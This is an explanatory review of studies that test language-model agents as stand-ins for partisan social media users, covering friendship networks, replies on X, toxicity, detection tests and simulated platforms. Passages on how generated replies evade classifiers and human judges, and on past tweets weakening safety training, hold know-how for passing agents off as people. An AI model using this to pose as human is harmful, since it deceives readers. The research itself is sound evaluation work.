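The order of facts in the persona usually mattered less than the choice of model, but its effect could be large. With lists of 25, Llama 3.1 8B overcounted the Republican friends of Republicans by 1.02 when the vote came first in the persona and by only 0.04 when it came last.

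### The same sorting with different friends

Two networks can sort people by party equally strongly and still give the same person different friends. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are Democrats, and Dee, Eve and Fay are Republicans.

| Person | Friends in network A | Friends in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (Democrat) | Ben, Cal | Ben, Dee |
| Ben (Democrat) | Ann, Eve | Ann, Cal |
| Cal (Democrat) | Ann, Fay | Ben, Fay |
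| Dee (Republican) | Eve, Fay | Ann, Eve |
| Eve (Republican) | Ben, Dee | Dee, Fay |
| Fay (Republican) | Cal, Dee | Cal, Eve |

Both networks have four friendships within parties and two across, so the E-I index is −0.33 in each. Both are also rings of six people, so any test of structure would give identical results for them. But Ann has no Republican friends in network A, while half her friends are Republicans in network B. If the real Ann told the survey that none of her friends were Republicans, only network A matches her answer. The reverse is true for Ben.

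Tonin and colleagues looked for this in their own networks by pairing runs of the same model whose political assortativity differed by less than 0.02. They then measured how much each persona's exposure changed between the two runs. Among networks that had passed all five structural tests, exposure for the smaller Qwen's agents changed by about one point on the five-point scale for several combinations of voter and friend. Exposure for Llama 3.1 70B's Democrats and Republicans changed little, but this is a limited achievement because exposure has little room to vary when every Democrat has only Democratic friends.

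The example also shows a weakness in the errors by model in the previous table. If network A is the truth, Ann has too many Republican friends in network B and Ben has too few, but the two errors cancel in an average over Democrats. The table's errors are averages of this kind, so one near zero doesn't show that a model places each person correctly, although a large one does prove that it misplaces people.

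### How well a survey can judge the agents

The survey records what people believe about the politics of their friends and relatives. Some respondents will be wrong, particularly about people with whom they never discuss politics. Tonin and colleagues accept this and treat the answers as a measure of how people perceive their political surroundings.

Converting friends into survey answers also adds error. The five equal bands turn 10% into a 1, which the survey defines as "none", and 90% into "all". But someone with nine Democratic friends and one Republican would be unlikely to tell an interviewer that none of their friends are Republicans. The conversion therefore makes agents with mostly one-sided friends look more segregated than people with the same friends would say they are. This can't explain the whole gap for Llama 3.1 70B, whose agents often had no friends from the other party.

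A harder problem is that the survey question covers family. Nobody chooses their parents, and people mostly meet friends through school, work and neighbours, whereas the agents choose freely among 99 strangers from across the country. A model that predicted exactly whom Americans would prefer as friends might still produce networks more segregated than those in the survey, because it leaves out the circumstances that bring people together with those they would not have picked. The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether the networks resemble people's social circles, but it is poor evidence that the agents choose friends as people would. It is even less useful for judging follows on a platform, where people do choose strangers. Mosleh and colleagues' follow-back experiments are closer to that decision.

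The sample of 100 people is also too small to say much about some groups. All five models underestimated the number of Democrats that Hispanic respondents know, and overestimated it for atheists and people who did not finish high school. The sample has only 12 Hispanic respondents, eight atheists and eight people without a high school diploma. Running each setting ten times reduces randomness in the models' answers but adds no people, so these patterns could be specific to the respondents in the sample.

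The nine models in the two studies date from 2024 or earlier, and Tonin and colleagues ran compressed versions of the two largest open ones. Current models may behave differently. Within these model families, though, larger models did not produce more realistic politics. In Tonin and colleagues' list prompts, the larger Llama and Qwen models separated the parties more than their smaller versions did. In Chang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, which is far more capable than GPT-3.5, was the one that produced no friendships between Democrats and Republicans.

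## Agents replying in place of real X users

Tonin and colleagues could check each agent's friends against one real person's survey answers, but the survey didn't cover how that person talks to opponents. Posts on X do show this, so a researcher can take a tweet that a real user answered, have an agent answer it in that user's place, and compare the two replies.

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents reply in place of 1,186 real X users, using a public collection of 21 million interactions about the 2024 US presidential election. They chose users with at least 50 recorded tweets, which gave them enough text to estimate each person's politics. A journal version followed in January 2026.

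### A score or thirty tweets

The researchers prompted the agents in two ways. The first prompt describes the user only by a leaning score between −1 and +1, and explains that values near −1 mean support for someone like Kamala Harris or Joe Biden and values near +1 mean support for Donald Trump. The second leaves out the score and gives the user's account names, biography and 30 past tweets, from which the model has to infer the person's politics. Both prompts include the conversation so far and ask for a reply of at most 100 characters. The researchers tested a larger and a smaller model from each of Google, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek.

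A classifier labels each of a user's tweets as pro-Republican (+1), pro-Democratic (−1) or neutral (0), and the leaning score is the average of these labels. Users above 0.25 count as Republicans and users below −0.25 as Democrats. A tweet is neutral unless it explicitly supports one side. A user with 13 pro-Republican tweets and 37 neutral ones therefore scores 0.26 and counts as a Republican, despite rarely declaring a side even in an election year.

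Agents given only the score often didn't declare a political side either. When DeepSeek played a Republican, about 45% of its replies were pro-Republican with only the score and 95% with the 30 tweets. Among users labelled neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13% when the tweets were added.

The second prompt therefore produced agents that nearly always sounded like their party, which is more than the real users did. Nudo and colleagues measure this with an ideological consistency score:

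consistency = 1 − average of |*C* − *s*| / 2

*C* is the user's group (−1, 0 or +1) and *s* is the label of a single reply. A Republican who writes half of their replies in support of the party and half in neutral terms has a consistency of 0.75. An agent that supports the party in 95% of its replies and is neutral in the rest scores 0.975. The best agent matches the person's score, and a higher score indicates a caricature. With the score prompt, most agents playing Republicans fell below the human level. With past tweets, agents playing partisans generally rose above it, and the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models changed the most. The larger Gemini model came closest to the real users' politics.

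### Replies that take a side

The paper's supplement lists how many replies the classifier assigned to each leaning. For the three larger models, the percentages calculated from these counts show how far the second prompt shifted the whole conversation.

| Who wrote the replies | Pro-Democratic | Neutral | Pro-Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| DeepSeek, score only | 15% | 54% | 31% |
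| DeepSeek, past tweets | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| Mistral, score only | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| Mistral, past tweets | 61% | 13% | 26% |
| Gemini, score only | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Gemini, past tweets | 42% | 36% | 22% |

In this table, DeepSeek with only the score nearly matches the human mix of replies, but as with the friendship networks, the overall match hides errors about individual people. It wrote pro-Republican replies for fewer than half of the tweets that Republicans had answered. On these figures, more than half of its pro-Republican replies must have come from agents playing neutral or Democratic users.

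When given users' past tweets, DeepSeek and Mistral agents wrote about three times as many pro-Democratic replies as the people they were imitating, and somewhat fewer pro-Republican ones. This turned a discussion that leaned Republican into one that leaned heavily Democratic. Many users labelled neutral may be Democrats who seldom name a party, and the models may have detected their politics and stated them outright. The models may also lean Democratic themselves, as Piao and colleagues found with several of the models they used. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

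Nudo and colleagues report that the models exaggerated both sides but caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. The exaggeration is well supported, but they offer little numerical support for the difference between the two sides. Their clearest evidence is a comparison of hashtags, where they describe the excess in Republican tweets as slight. The supplement shows the opposite pattern for DeepSeek. Hashtags were about 19 times as frequent in its pro-Democratic replies as in real ones, and about 14 times as frequent in its pro-Republican replies.

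Real users in these conversations used hashtags and emojis sparingly, with a hashtag in roughly one reply in 25. The larger Mistral model, given past tweets, put one in about half of its pro-Democratic replies. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users, and several models used hashtags such as #MAGA 10 to 15 times as often. Past tweets did not cause all of this overuse, since DeepSeek put hashtags in about 80% of its partisan replies when given only the score. Adding past tweets reduced its hashtag use somewhat but increased its emoji use.

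A reply can also support the user's party and still make no sense as a response. In one of the paper's examples, a tweet scolds non-voters and anti-Biden protest voters for putting democracy at risk. The real user replied with a warning against voting for Biden. The agent, running on Google's smaller model, also took the anti-Biden side, attacking the radical left and calling Biden a menace. But it began with "Exactly!", as if it agreed with the tweet.

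### From too polite to too hostile

Nudo and colleagues counted a reply as toxic if Perspective API, the classifier used for most toxicity scores, rated it above 0.6. About 5% of the real replies met that threshold. Agents given only a leaning score seldom wrote toxic replies, whichever model they ran on. When the researchers also supplied past tweets, toxicity rose, and both Google models exceeded the human rate.

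A model trained to be a polite assistant is unlikely to insult anyone when its prompt contains only a number. Thirty tweets, some of them abusive, give it a style to continue. Nudo and colleagues infer that the examples weaken the effect of safety training.

They also checked whether the agents merely matched the abuse in their prompts. For each reply, they calculated the share of the user's 30 tweets in the prompt that were no more toxic than the reply. If an agent's replies varied in toxicity as its user's tweets did, these shares would be spread evenly from 0% to 100%. For most models, the shares were concentrated above 50%. Google's models had a sharp peak at 100%, where a reply is at least as toxic as every tweet in the prompt.

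The ranking probably overstates the exaggeration somewhat, because the agents were replying to political tweets and people may be ruder in such replies than in their other tweets. A fair benchmark would be the rank of the user's real reply among the same 30 tweets, but the researchers ranked only the agents' replies. The 5% human rate doesn't have this problem because it is also based on replies. Only Google's models exceeded that rate.

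Models also understated emotion in other tests that gave them no sample of the person's writing. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Fan and colleagues had three open models and Anthropic's Claude continue and reply to climate-change posts from Twitter and Reddit. All four wrote with less emotional intensity than people did.

The amount of hostility therefore depends heavily on the prompt, so matching real users' average hostility, as Törnberg and colleagues did, is weak evidence that agents behave like partisans. Stronger evidence would be agents becoming hostile on the same occasions as the people they stand in for.

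### Hostile on the right occasions

Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, collected political tweets by members of the US and German parliaments from the first half of 2023, along with ordinary users' replies. They then used a small Llama model to write the politicians' posts and the users' replies. In one version they only prompted the model with examples, and in the other they first trained it further on real posts and replies (fine-tuning).

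The researchers ran the real and generated texts through the same classifiers and correlated the results. A correlation of 1 would mean the agent's replies were most hateful exactly where the real replies were, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Replies by ordinary users | Prompted only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| English, offensive | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| English, hateful | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| German, offensive | 0.14 | 0.28 |
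| German, hateful | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped with English replies, but even with a correlation of 0.57, the agent's offensiveness accounts for only about a third of the variation in the real user's. The German figures are so low and vary so much between test samples that they show almost no skill. Münker and colleagues suspect that the classifiers, built for English, don't work well on German text, so some of the failure may be due to measurement. Fine-tuning didn't help with every kind of English text either. For the American politicians' own posts, it lowered the correlation for hate from 0.33 to 0.20, although the difference is within the noise.

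Correlations also can't detect exaggeration. An agent that was twice as offensive as its user on every occasion would still have a correlation of 1. Nudo and colleagues measured how much hostility the agents produced, while Münker and colleagues measured whether the agents were hostile in the same places as their users. The two studies complement each other because an agent could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

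The same researchers also trained a separate model to predict whether a given user would reply to a tweet. It was right 98% of the time in English and about 70% in German. The English result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers treated every tweet a user hadn't answered as one the user had chosen to ignore, even though most people never see most tweets. The model may largely have learned which politicians a user follows, which is useful for a simulation but doesn't explain much about what provokes a partisan into replying.

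In the published version, Münker and colleagues (2026) add that their results mainly describe very active users, because only they had written enough for the model to learn from. These users may also be easier to imitate if they repeat themselves. In English, the fine-tuned model's replies shared 39% of their words with the real ones, which is surprisingly high for free text. The researchers did not publish the data or the fitted models because the people they imitated hadn't consented.

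### A classifier as the judge

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could find any difference between agents and people, in hostility or anything else. They had nine open models reply to real messages in place of 250 users on X, 492 users of Reddit's main political forum, and 59 clusters of similar accounts on Bluesky, a platform similar to X.

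They then trained a classifier to tell the generated replies from an equal number of human ones, and tested it on replies it hadn't seen, where guessing would be right half the time. When the agents had only a persona, which GPT-4o had written from a sample of the user's replies, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. X was the easiest platform to imitate.

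The researchers next tried to make the replies more human, adding one technique at a time.

| Addition | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Persona describing the user | None, or slightly higher |
| Ten of the user's past replies | 2 to 6 points lower |
| Related past posts by the user | 2 to 10 points lower |
| Fine-tuning on real replies | Mixed, sometimes much higher |
| Choosing the most human-looking of 20 replies | Usually another 5 to 10 points lower |

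After all this, the classifier was still right about 70% to 80% of the time. The first row matters most for simulations of partisan networks, because Larooij and Törnberg's agents, and those of Michailidis and colleagues, write their posts from a persona alone, and a persona was the one addition that didn't help. Examples of the person's own writing did help. Nudo and colleagues measured something different when they found that past tweets turned their agents into caricatures. The tweets also made the agents' vocabulary more like real users', so an agent can sound more like the person and also be more partisan.

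Pagan and colleagues found a similar conflict between style and meaning. They scored how close each generated reply was in meaning to the real user's reply. The techniques that made the text harder to detect lowered this score, from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit. Picking the reply closest in meaning to the real one from 20 candidates raised the score a lot, but the chosen replies were often no harder to detect. This method also needs the real reply in advance, so it wouldn't work for simulating conversations that never happened.

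A second, simpler classifier showed which features distinguished the two kinds of text. Toxicity was among the strongest for nearly all models on all three platforms, and on X the numbers of hashtags and emojis also stood out. Better prompting largely removed the differences in hashtags and emojis, but toxicity remained a strong signal and became relatively more important on X and Reddit. The ranking reflects only how useful each feature is for telling the texts apart, so it doesn't show whether the agents were too toxic or too mild.

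In this test, base models, which have only learned to continue text, were harder to detect than instruction-tuned models. Instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to be helpful and polite. Pagan and colleagues attribute the difference to regularities of style that this extra training introduces, which suggests that politeness explains at least some of the toxicity signal. Most researchers who simulate partisans use instruction-tuned models, partly because base models don't reliably follow a prompt.

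Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did no better than the version with 8 billion. Both are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so this comparison doesn't show whether a frontier model would be equally easy to detect.

### People as the judges

Human judges find the task much harder. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 people compared pairs of Reddit conversations with the same opening post, the same number of commenters and comments of about the same length. A language model had written every comment in one conversation of each pair. The judges knew this and had to pick the human conversation.

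The judges identified the real conversation 61% of the time and mistook the generated one for it in the other 39% of cases. They were right 56% of the time against Meta's Llama 3 70B and 66% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o. Bouleimen and colleagues point out that 39% is above the 30% error rate that people often treat as the pass mark for the Turing test. That benchmark is too generous here, because judges who guessed would be wrong 50% of the time. The judges did better than chance, though only slightly against Llama.

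Conversations of eight comments were the easiest to judge. With 16 comments, accuracy fell close to chance, perhaps because people stopped reading carefully. The 58 most accurate judges mostly mentioned style, saying the generated comments were too polished and polite and lacked slang and sarcasm. About a fifth also noticed that the commenters agreed with one another too much or had no personality.

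That last cue matters most for simulated partisans, who are supposed to disagree. The test doesn't show how often they would pass, because its posts covered subjects such as food, sports and relationships, and its agents had no personas. A political argument would require the hostility that the judges found missing, but it could also make the agents' task easier, since partisan replies on X are often short and full of slogans.

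### Real people among polarised agents

In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) had 122 experienced social media users read, like and comment for ten minutes on a simulated platform with 30 agents. The discussion was about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Some participants met agents with moderate views and others met polarised ones. The platform favoured posts for the policy, posts against it or neither.

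Participants found the polarised discussion far more emotional and more concerned with groups, with less acknowledgement of uncertainty. The difference in perceived emotion was 1.53 standard deviations, so a random participant from the polarised version would give a higher emotion rating than one from the moderate version about 86% of the time.

The agents' instructions largely explain this. An extended version, *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2025), lists what the model was told to write at each strength of opinion. The instructions include emotional language, dehumanising opponents and portraying their views as threats for the strongest opinions, and balanced arguments and expressions of uncertainty for the weakest. Participants noticed these differences, which shows that a model can follow such instructions clearly enough for people to notice.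 It isn't evidence that the agents argue as real partisans do, because the experiment had no feed written by people to compare them with.

Participants wrote an average of 0.77 comments each among moderate agents and 0.28 among polarised ones. Most had fairly moderate views on basic income, and Donkers and Ziegler suggest that people withdrew when everyone around them was far from their position. The polarised discussion also changed how much people's opinions moved, and this effect was not explained by how emotional or one-sided they thought the posts were. A group of agents can apparently influence people whether or not it is realistic.

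In the same paper, the researchers also ran simulations without people, in which much of the hostility came from the researchers' own assumptions. A formula, not the language model, determines how an agent's opinion moves and whether it reacts to a post, and one number in the formula sets how readily agents respond to views they reject. When that number was zero, polarised agents never interacted with the other side, whatever their feeds contained. They argued across the divide only when the researchers raised the number and the two camps were connected. The simulations can reproduce the pattern that Conover and colleagues found on Twitter, where people retweeted their own side and mentioned the other, but only because the researchers set the agents to respond to the other side.

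### Why people accept what a classifier rejects

Differences between the tests explain part of the gap between people and classifiers. The judges read casual conversations, while Pagan and colleagues tested their classifier on political replies on Reddit and replies on two other platforms. The models and prompts also differed. The two results are closer than they seem, because people did better than chance and the classifier was still wrong about a quarter of the time after every improvement.

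The main reason for the gap is that many of the differences show only in large numbers of replies. Suppose 5% of real replies are toxic, as in Nudo and colleagues' data, but only 1% of an agent's are. Ten non-toxic replies in a row would occur about 60% of the time with real users and 90% of the time with agents, so seeing them tells a reader little. A hundred in a row would occur less than 1% of the time with real users and 37% of the time with agents. A classifier trains on thousands of replies, far more than a person would read to judge whether the writer is an agent.

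Vocabulary follows the same pattern. Nudo and colleagues found that the agents' wording was more varied than people's in a small sample of tweets and more repetitive in a large one. Some Trump supporters do write replies with a flag emoji and #MAGA, so a single reply like that looks plausible, but the agents write them far too often. The exaggeration may even help convince a casual reader that an agent is a real user, because the reader expects partisans to sound partisan.

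Unlike the judges, the classifier had also trained on labelled replies from the model it had to detect. That makes it a good test of whether the agents' replies differ from those of real users, which researchers need to know before using agents as stand-ins for people. It doesn't show that a platform could catch a hostile campaign that used an unknown model.

The human result matters more for deceiving people. Somebody scrolling through X sees a reply without the real version beside it, so the error rate in ordinary use would probably be higher than 39%. Even Mosleh, Martel and Rand's simple retweeting accounts, which couldn't write replies, escaped suspicion at a glance.

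An agent is easier to detect from months of posts than from a single reply. If a classifier correctly labels 75% of single replies and its errors are independent, a majority vote over nine replies from the same account would be right about 95% of the time. The errors probably aren't fully independent, since some users are easier to imitate than others, so the real gain would be smaller.

A simulation's results depend on thousands of posts. If agents exaggerate party loyalty in every reply, other agents react to those replies, and a small error in each one could change the whole network. The tests that imitated users of X, Bluesky and Reddit compared single replies to real messages, so they can't show how such errors build up. In Bouleimen and colleagues' conversations, the model wrote each comment after reading the generated ones before it, but those threads had at most 16 comments, no personas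 and no politics, so they can't show how hostility spreads once partisan agents answer one another.

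## Simulated platforms beside records of real ones

To study how agents behave together over several weeks, researchers have run populations of them and compared counts of their activity with the same counts from a real platform's records. The populations include 100 simulated Italian voters, about 600 simulated users of a technology forum, and tens of thousands of agents on Chirper.ai, a public website where only agents post.

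The value of a match between a simulated platform and a real one depends on what the researchers supplied. If they set the number of right-wing agents from platform data, a realistic number at the end does not count as a success for the simulation.

The Italian and forum studies both use Y Social, software that Rossetti and colleagues released in 2024 to imitate a social media site. A server stores the accounts, posts and follows and selects which posts to show. In each virtual hour, the program activates some of the agents.

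### One hundred Italian voters

In the 2026 conference paper *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues started from 19.1 million tweets that 618,089 accounts posted around the Italian general election of September 2022. They assigned each user to the Right, the Centre-Left, the centrist Third Pole or the Five Star Movement (M5S), depending on which grouping's politicians the user had retweeted most.

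Each agent received a coalition, an average level of toxicity and an activity level from these data. The activity level is

activity = min(log(1 + *n*) / log(1 + *N*), 1)

where *n* is the number of tweets a user posted and *N* is the 99.5th percentile of that number. If *N* were 1,000, a user with 30 tweets would score about 0.5. Someone who tweeted 33 times as much would be only twice as active in the simulation. The logarithm limits the influence of outliers, but it also flattens the real gap between heavy and light users.

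The researchers wrote a short programme for each coalition on civil rights, immigration, nuclear energy and the *reddito di cittadinanza*, an income benefit for poor people. Every agent started with its coalition's position on all four, so two supporters of the Right began with identical opinions. The agents then chose whom to follow, whom to answer, what to write and whether to change their opinions.

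Composta and colleagues tested two models, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, both in uncensored versions that don't refuse controversial subjects. The agents began either with no follows or all following one another. The feed showed either random posts or, by default, mostly recent posts from followed accounts, ranked by popularity. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations ten times for 21 virtual days.

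### Who answered whom

The replies are the most useful data for studying partisan behaviour, since agents on Larooij and Törnberg's platform could not reply. For each run, Composta and colleagues calculated what share of each coalition's replies went to each of the four coalitions. They then correlated these shares with the real ones, separately for the four within-coalition shares and the twelve cross-coalition shares.

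With the smaller model, the median within-coalition correlation was 0.85 for the default feed and 0.6 for random posts. Composta and colleagues conclude that the agents reproduce contact within coalitions fairly well on average. About 91% of these correlations were not statistically significant, but that means little, because each was calculated from only four pairs of numbers and had to exceed 0.95 to be significant.

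A bigger problem is that the correlation can be high even if agents have no preference for their own side. The appendix gives the full set of shares for one combination, which uses the smaller model, no initial follows and random posts. In the next table, "from itself" is the share of a coalition's replies that stayed inside it, and "from others" is the average share of the other coalitions' replies that went to it.

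| Coalition answered | Agents, from itself | Agents, from others | Twitter, from itself | Twitter, from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-Left | 23% | 28% | 35% | 30% |
| M5S | 11% | 12% | 23% | 12% |
| Right | 31% | 31% | 37% | 19% |
| Third Pole | 29% | 31% | 34% | 30% |

On Twitter, members of each coalition replied to one another more than members of other coalitions replied to them, and the difference was large for the Right and M5S. This wasn't true of any coalition among the agents. The two "from itself" columns still correlate at about 0.94, mainly because M5S, whose size the researchers took from the data, is small and gets few replies in both. Agents with the default feed may have favoured their own side, but the correlations aren't enough to tell.

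These agents had a party's whole programme in every prompt, yet they answered opponents as readily as allies. American agents that could only repost and follow split almost completely, so the kind of action may matter as much as the persona. The set-up also encouraged replies to opponents, because the feed was unrelated to an agent's politics and the prompt for comments tells the agent to engage directly with somebody in the conversation.

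Replies between coalitions matched less well, with median correlations between 0.17 and 0.4. The correlations were significant in about a third of the runs, more than chance would produce, but the sizes of the coalitions could also explain much of that.

The agents were also too mild. Each comment prompt specified a level of toxicity, and the researchers had measured each real user's average. In the combination shown above, the most toxic 5% of real replies scored above roughly 0.5 to 0.6, regardless of which coalition was replying to which. For the agents, that threshold ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 and was highest for replies within the Right. Almost none of the toxicity correlations were significant, but this is a less clear failure than the low toxicity, because the real figures differ so little between coalitions that there was hardly a pattern to reproduce.

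### Opinions compared with a formula

At the end of each virtual day, the model gives every agent that was active one of five labels on each issue it discussed, from strongly opposed to strongly supportive. Composta and colleagues compared these changes with a standard formula, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and not with the Twitter data. In its simplest form, the formula is

new opinion = *s* × (average opinion of neighbours) + (1 − *s*) × (own initial opinion)

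where *s* is a person's susceptibility. Someone with *s* = 0 never changes, and someone with *s* = 1 simply adopts the average of the people around them.

The agents' opinions and the formula's predictions mostly drifted towards neutral, but at different speeds. On nuclear energy, the agents of the Right and the Third Pole jumped to the middle, while the formula moved them there gradually. The scale of five labels leaves little room for small changes. On civil rights, the Third Pole's agents moved to full support and the other agents kept their positions, whereas the formula moved the other three coalitions towards the middle.

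Agreement with this formula is weak evidence about voters. The formula only averages opinions, so it can never move anyone beyond the most extreme starting opinion, which rules out some kinds of polarisation in advance. The tweets might have shown whether Italians changed their positions on nuclear power during those weeks, but the study didn't examine this, so it is unknown whether the simulated opinion changes match real ones.

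Composta and colleagues call their work exploratory. They note that 21 days was too short for slower changes to appear and that agents almost never unfollowed anyone.

### Thirty months of a technology forum

A single run can resemble a real platform by luck. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 runs of the same simulation with 30 separate 30-day periods on a real forum. The forum was v/technology on Voat, a defunct Reddit-like site that attracted many far-right users.

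The forum was nonpartisan and mostly covered ordinary technology news. Tomašević and colleagues gave every agent one of four right-of-centre leanings, so the study can't test contact between parties, though it can test whether agents behave like a community at all.

The researchers set the population, its turnover and the rates of posting and replying using ten 30-day samples from the forum. They also gave the agents 1,000 links that the forum's users had shared. Every agent ran on Dolphin Mistral, an uncensored model with 24 billion parameters. The agents had no memory between actions and saw at most three earlier messages when they opened a thread.

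| Per 30 days | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 |
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| Users active per day | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Messages per thread | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Pairs of users in contact who met more than once | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Opening posts written by the top 1% of users | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Connections held by the top 1% of users | 7.2% | 20.3% |
| Users in the largest connected group | 66.5% | 85.3% |
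| Average toxicity, opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Average toxicity, comments | 0.161 | 0.189 |

The top three rows count as matches because their 99% confidence intervals overlap. They overlap partly because the real forum varied so much from month to month. Its monthly number of opening posts had a standard deviation of 146, compared with 32 in the simulation. Tomašević and colleagues calculate that their test would reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

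The researchers also grouped the threads of each simulated month into about 24 topics and compared them with 140 topics from Voat. They found a similar Voat topic for 99.6% of the simulated ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the simulation's links came from Voat and the threshold for a match was lenient. In one run, a simulated topic about ranked-choice voting matched a Voat topic about layoffs in Silicon Valley with a similarity of 0.69, the average for all matches. The test also checks only whether the agents' topics existed on Voat, so a simulation that covered a sixth of the real topics could pass.

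Much of the difference lies in how activity was distributed among users. On Voat, six users in 600 wrote nearly a third of the opening posts, and a small, tightly connected core held the network together. The simulation spread activity over many moderately active agents, partly because the program capped each agent at ten actions per turn. Agents were also less likely to meet the same partner again, and they had no memory, so an agent couldn't recognise someone it had argued with before. This would be a serious gap in simulating partisans, because feuds and alliances depend on people remembering each other.

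### Toxicity in the wrong place

The simulated forum was slightly more toxic on average than the real one (0.143 against 0.119). These scores came from a classifier other than Perspective, so they are not comparable with those in most of the other studies. The averages understate the mismatch, because the agents' opening posts were almost four times as toxic as the real ones while their comments were less toxic. Agents that shared a link added commentary, whereas many real users presumably posted little more than the headline.

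Toxicity also correlated with depth in a thread (0.122), but this does not by itself show that arguments escalate. Opening posts are always at depth zero and are milder than comments, so the correlation would be positive even if the tone of the comments never changed.

A depth-shuffle test separates the two explanations. It reassigns the depths at random many times and recalculates the correlation each time. If arguments escalated, the true order would give a higher correlation than the shuffled ones. The real value was 0.122, and most of the shuffled correlations fell between 0.121 and 0.127, so the agents' comments did not become more toxic as threads went on. The shuffled correlations are centred well above zero, which implies that the shuffling left the difference between posts and comments intact.

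That result fits agents that saw three earlier messages and remembered nothing else. The test covers only the simulated threads, so it doesn't show whether Voat's users escalated. *Interaction Theater* (2026) reports even less back-and-forth on Moltbook, a newer platform where only agents post. Over three weeks, 95% of 3.5 million comments answered the opening post directly and only 5% answered another comment, so there were few exchanges between commenters that could escalate.

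Tomašević and colleagues also tested where the toxicity came from, in shorter runs of ten days. Replacing the personas with neutral ones cut average toxicity by 47%. Removing only the political leaning changed it much less, and the difference could have been chance. On this forum, the agents' hostility came from the personas but not mainly from their politics. The shorter runs had a much higher baseline toxicity than the main ones (0.459 compared with 0.143), so the percentages may not apply to the main runs.

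### Chirper.ai beside Mastodon

Anyone can create an agent on Chirper.ai, so no researcher designed its population. The user writes a short description, which a language model expands into a backstory, and the agent then posts, comments and follows others on its own. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), the platform runs its agents on a pool of models, so their behaviour can't be attributed to a single model.

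*Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares about 7.8 million posts and comments by 65,856 of these agents with 16 million posts from the largest server of Mastodon, a social network for people that is similar to X. The abstract lists over 117,000 Mastodon users, but the description of the data lists 177,355, so one figure is probably a typo.

The agents wrote longer messages than Mastodon's human users and used more emojis. They also mentioned other accounts far more often, in 31% of their messages compared with about 3% on Mastodon. Of these mentions, 232,858 were of accounts that the researchers had not collected, and 99.8% of those accounts didn't exist. Building a network from these mentions, as Conover and colleagues did with Twitter, would require removing the nonexistent accounts first.

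Abusive messages were uncommon, but many agents posted them. Zhu and colleagues flagged a message as abusive if a classifier scored it above 0.5 in any of 12 categories. Harassment, the most common category, applied to 1.5% of messages. Yet 31% of the agents whose creators had written nothing abusive in their descriptions posted at least one abusive message. The kinds of abuse more common among people on Mastodon were also more common among the agents, although this comparison covers only five categories.

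Abusive posts also drew a higher share of abusive comments, on average 16.7% compared with 2.0% under other posts, and these comments tended to echo the wording of the post. This resembles people answering in kind, but it may just reflect a model's tendency to continue in the style of the text it is given. Still, about five in six abusive comments appeared under posts that weren't abusive.

Creators can tell their agents to comment on particular posts, as Zhu and colleagues note, so people may have directed some of this behaviour.

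### Politics that nobody assigned

Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Hashemi and Macy (2026) measured politics in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, using about 7 million English posts by 32,000 Chirper agents over roughly a year. Nobody had assigned these agents a party. Creators could make an agent political, but the researchers had to infer its leaning from its posts.

Hashemi and Macy first measured similarity of any kind. On average, an agent's posts were 1.91 times as similar to those of agents it followed as to those of agents it didn't. They describe this as agents being 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents, but their formula compares similarity, not the likelihood of following. Agents also drifted away from their backstories over time, and connected agents became more alike, even among the 4,805 agents without a backstory. Hashemi and Macy treat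 this as evidence of social influence, but it would look the same if the whole platform had converged on a few subjects or if its operators had replaced the models.

Toxic agents were less clustered than toxic people. When one toxic post was enough to count an account as toxic, assortativity (the measure Tonin and colleagues used for votes) was 0.064 among the agents, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks, one built around a midterm election and the other around news. When the threshold was four toxic posts, assortativity rose to 0.100 among the agents and to 0.200 and 0.228 in the human networks.

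Hashemi and Macy searched the platform for posts containing any of 253 political terms and had GPT-4o mini label them as liberal, conservative, moderate or unclear. Fewer than 1% of all posts received a political label. To study who followed whom, they kept agents with at least five political posts and a clear leaning, which left 1,678 liberals and 310 conservatives.

That imbalance complicates the comparison with people. The table's last column shows what each measure would have been if the agents had ignored politics when choosing whom to follow.

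| Measure | Chirper | Human networks | If politics didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-group ties, relative to chance | 0.34 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Same-group ties, relative to chance | 1.23 | 1.40 | 1 |
| Polarisation score | 0.78 | 0.33–0.42 | About 0.69 |
| Assortativity | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0 |

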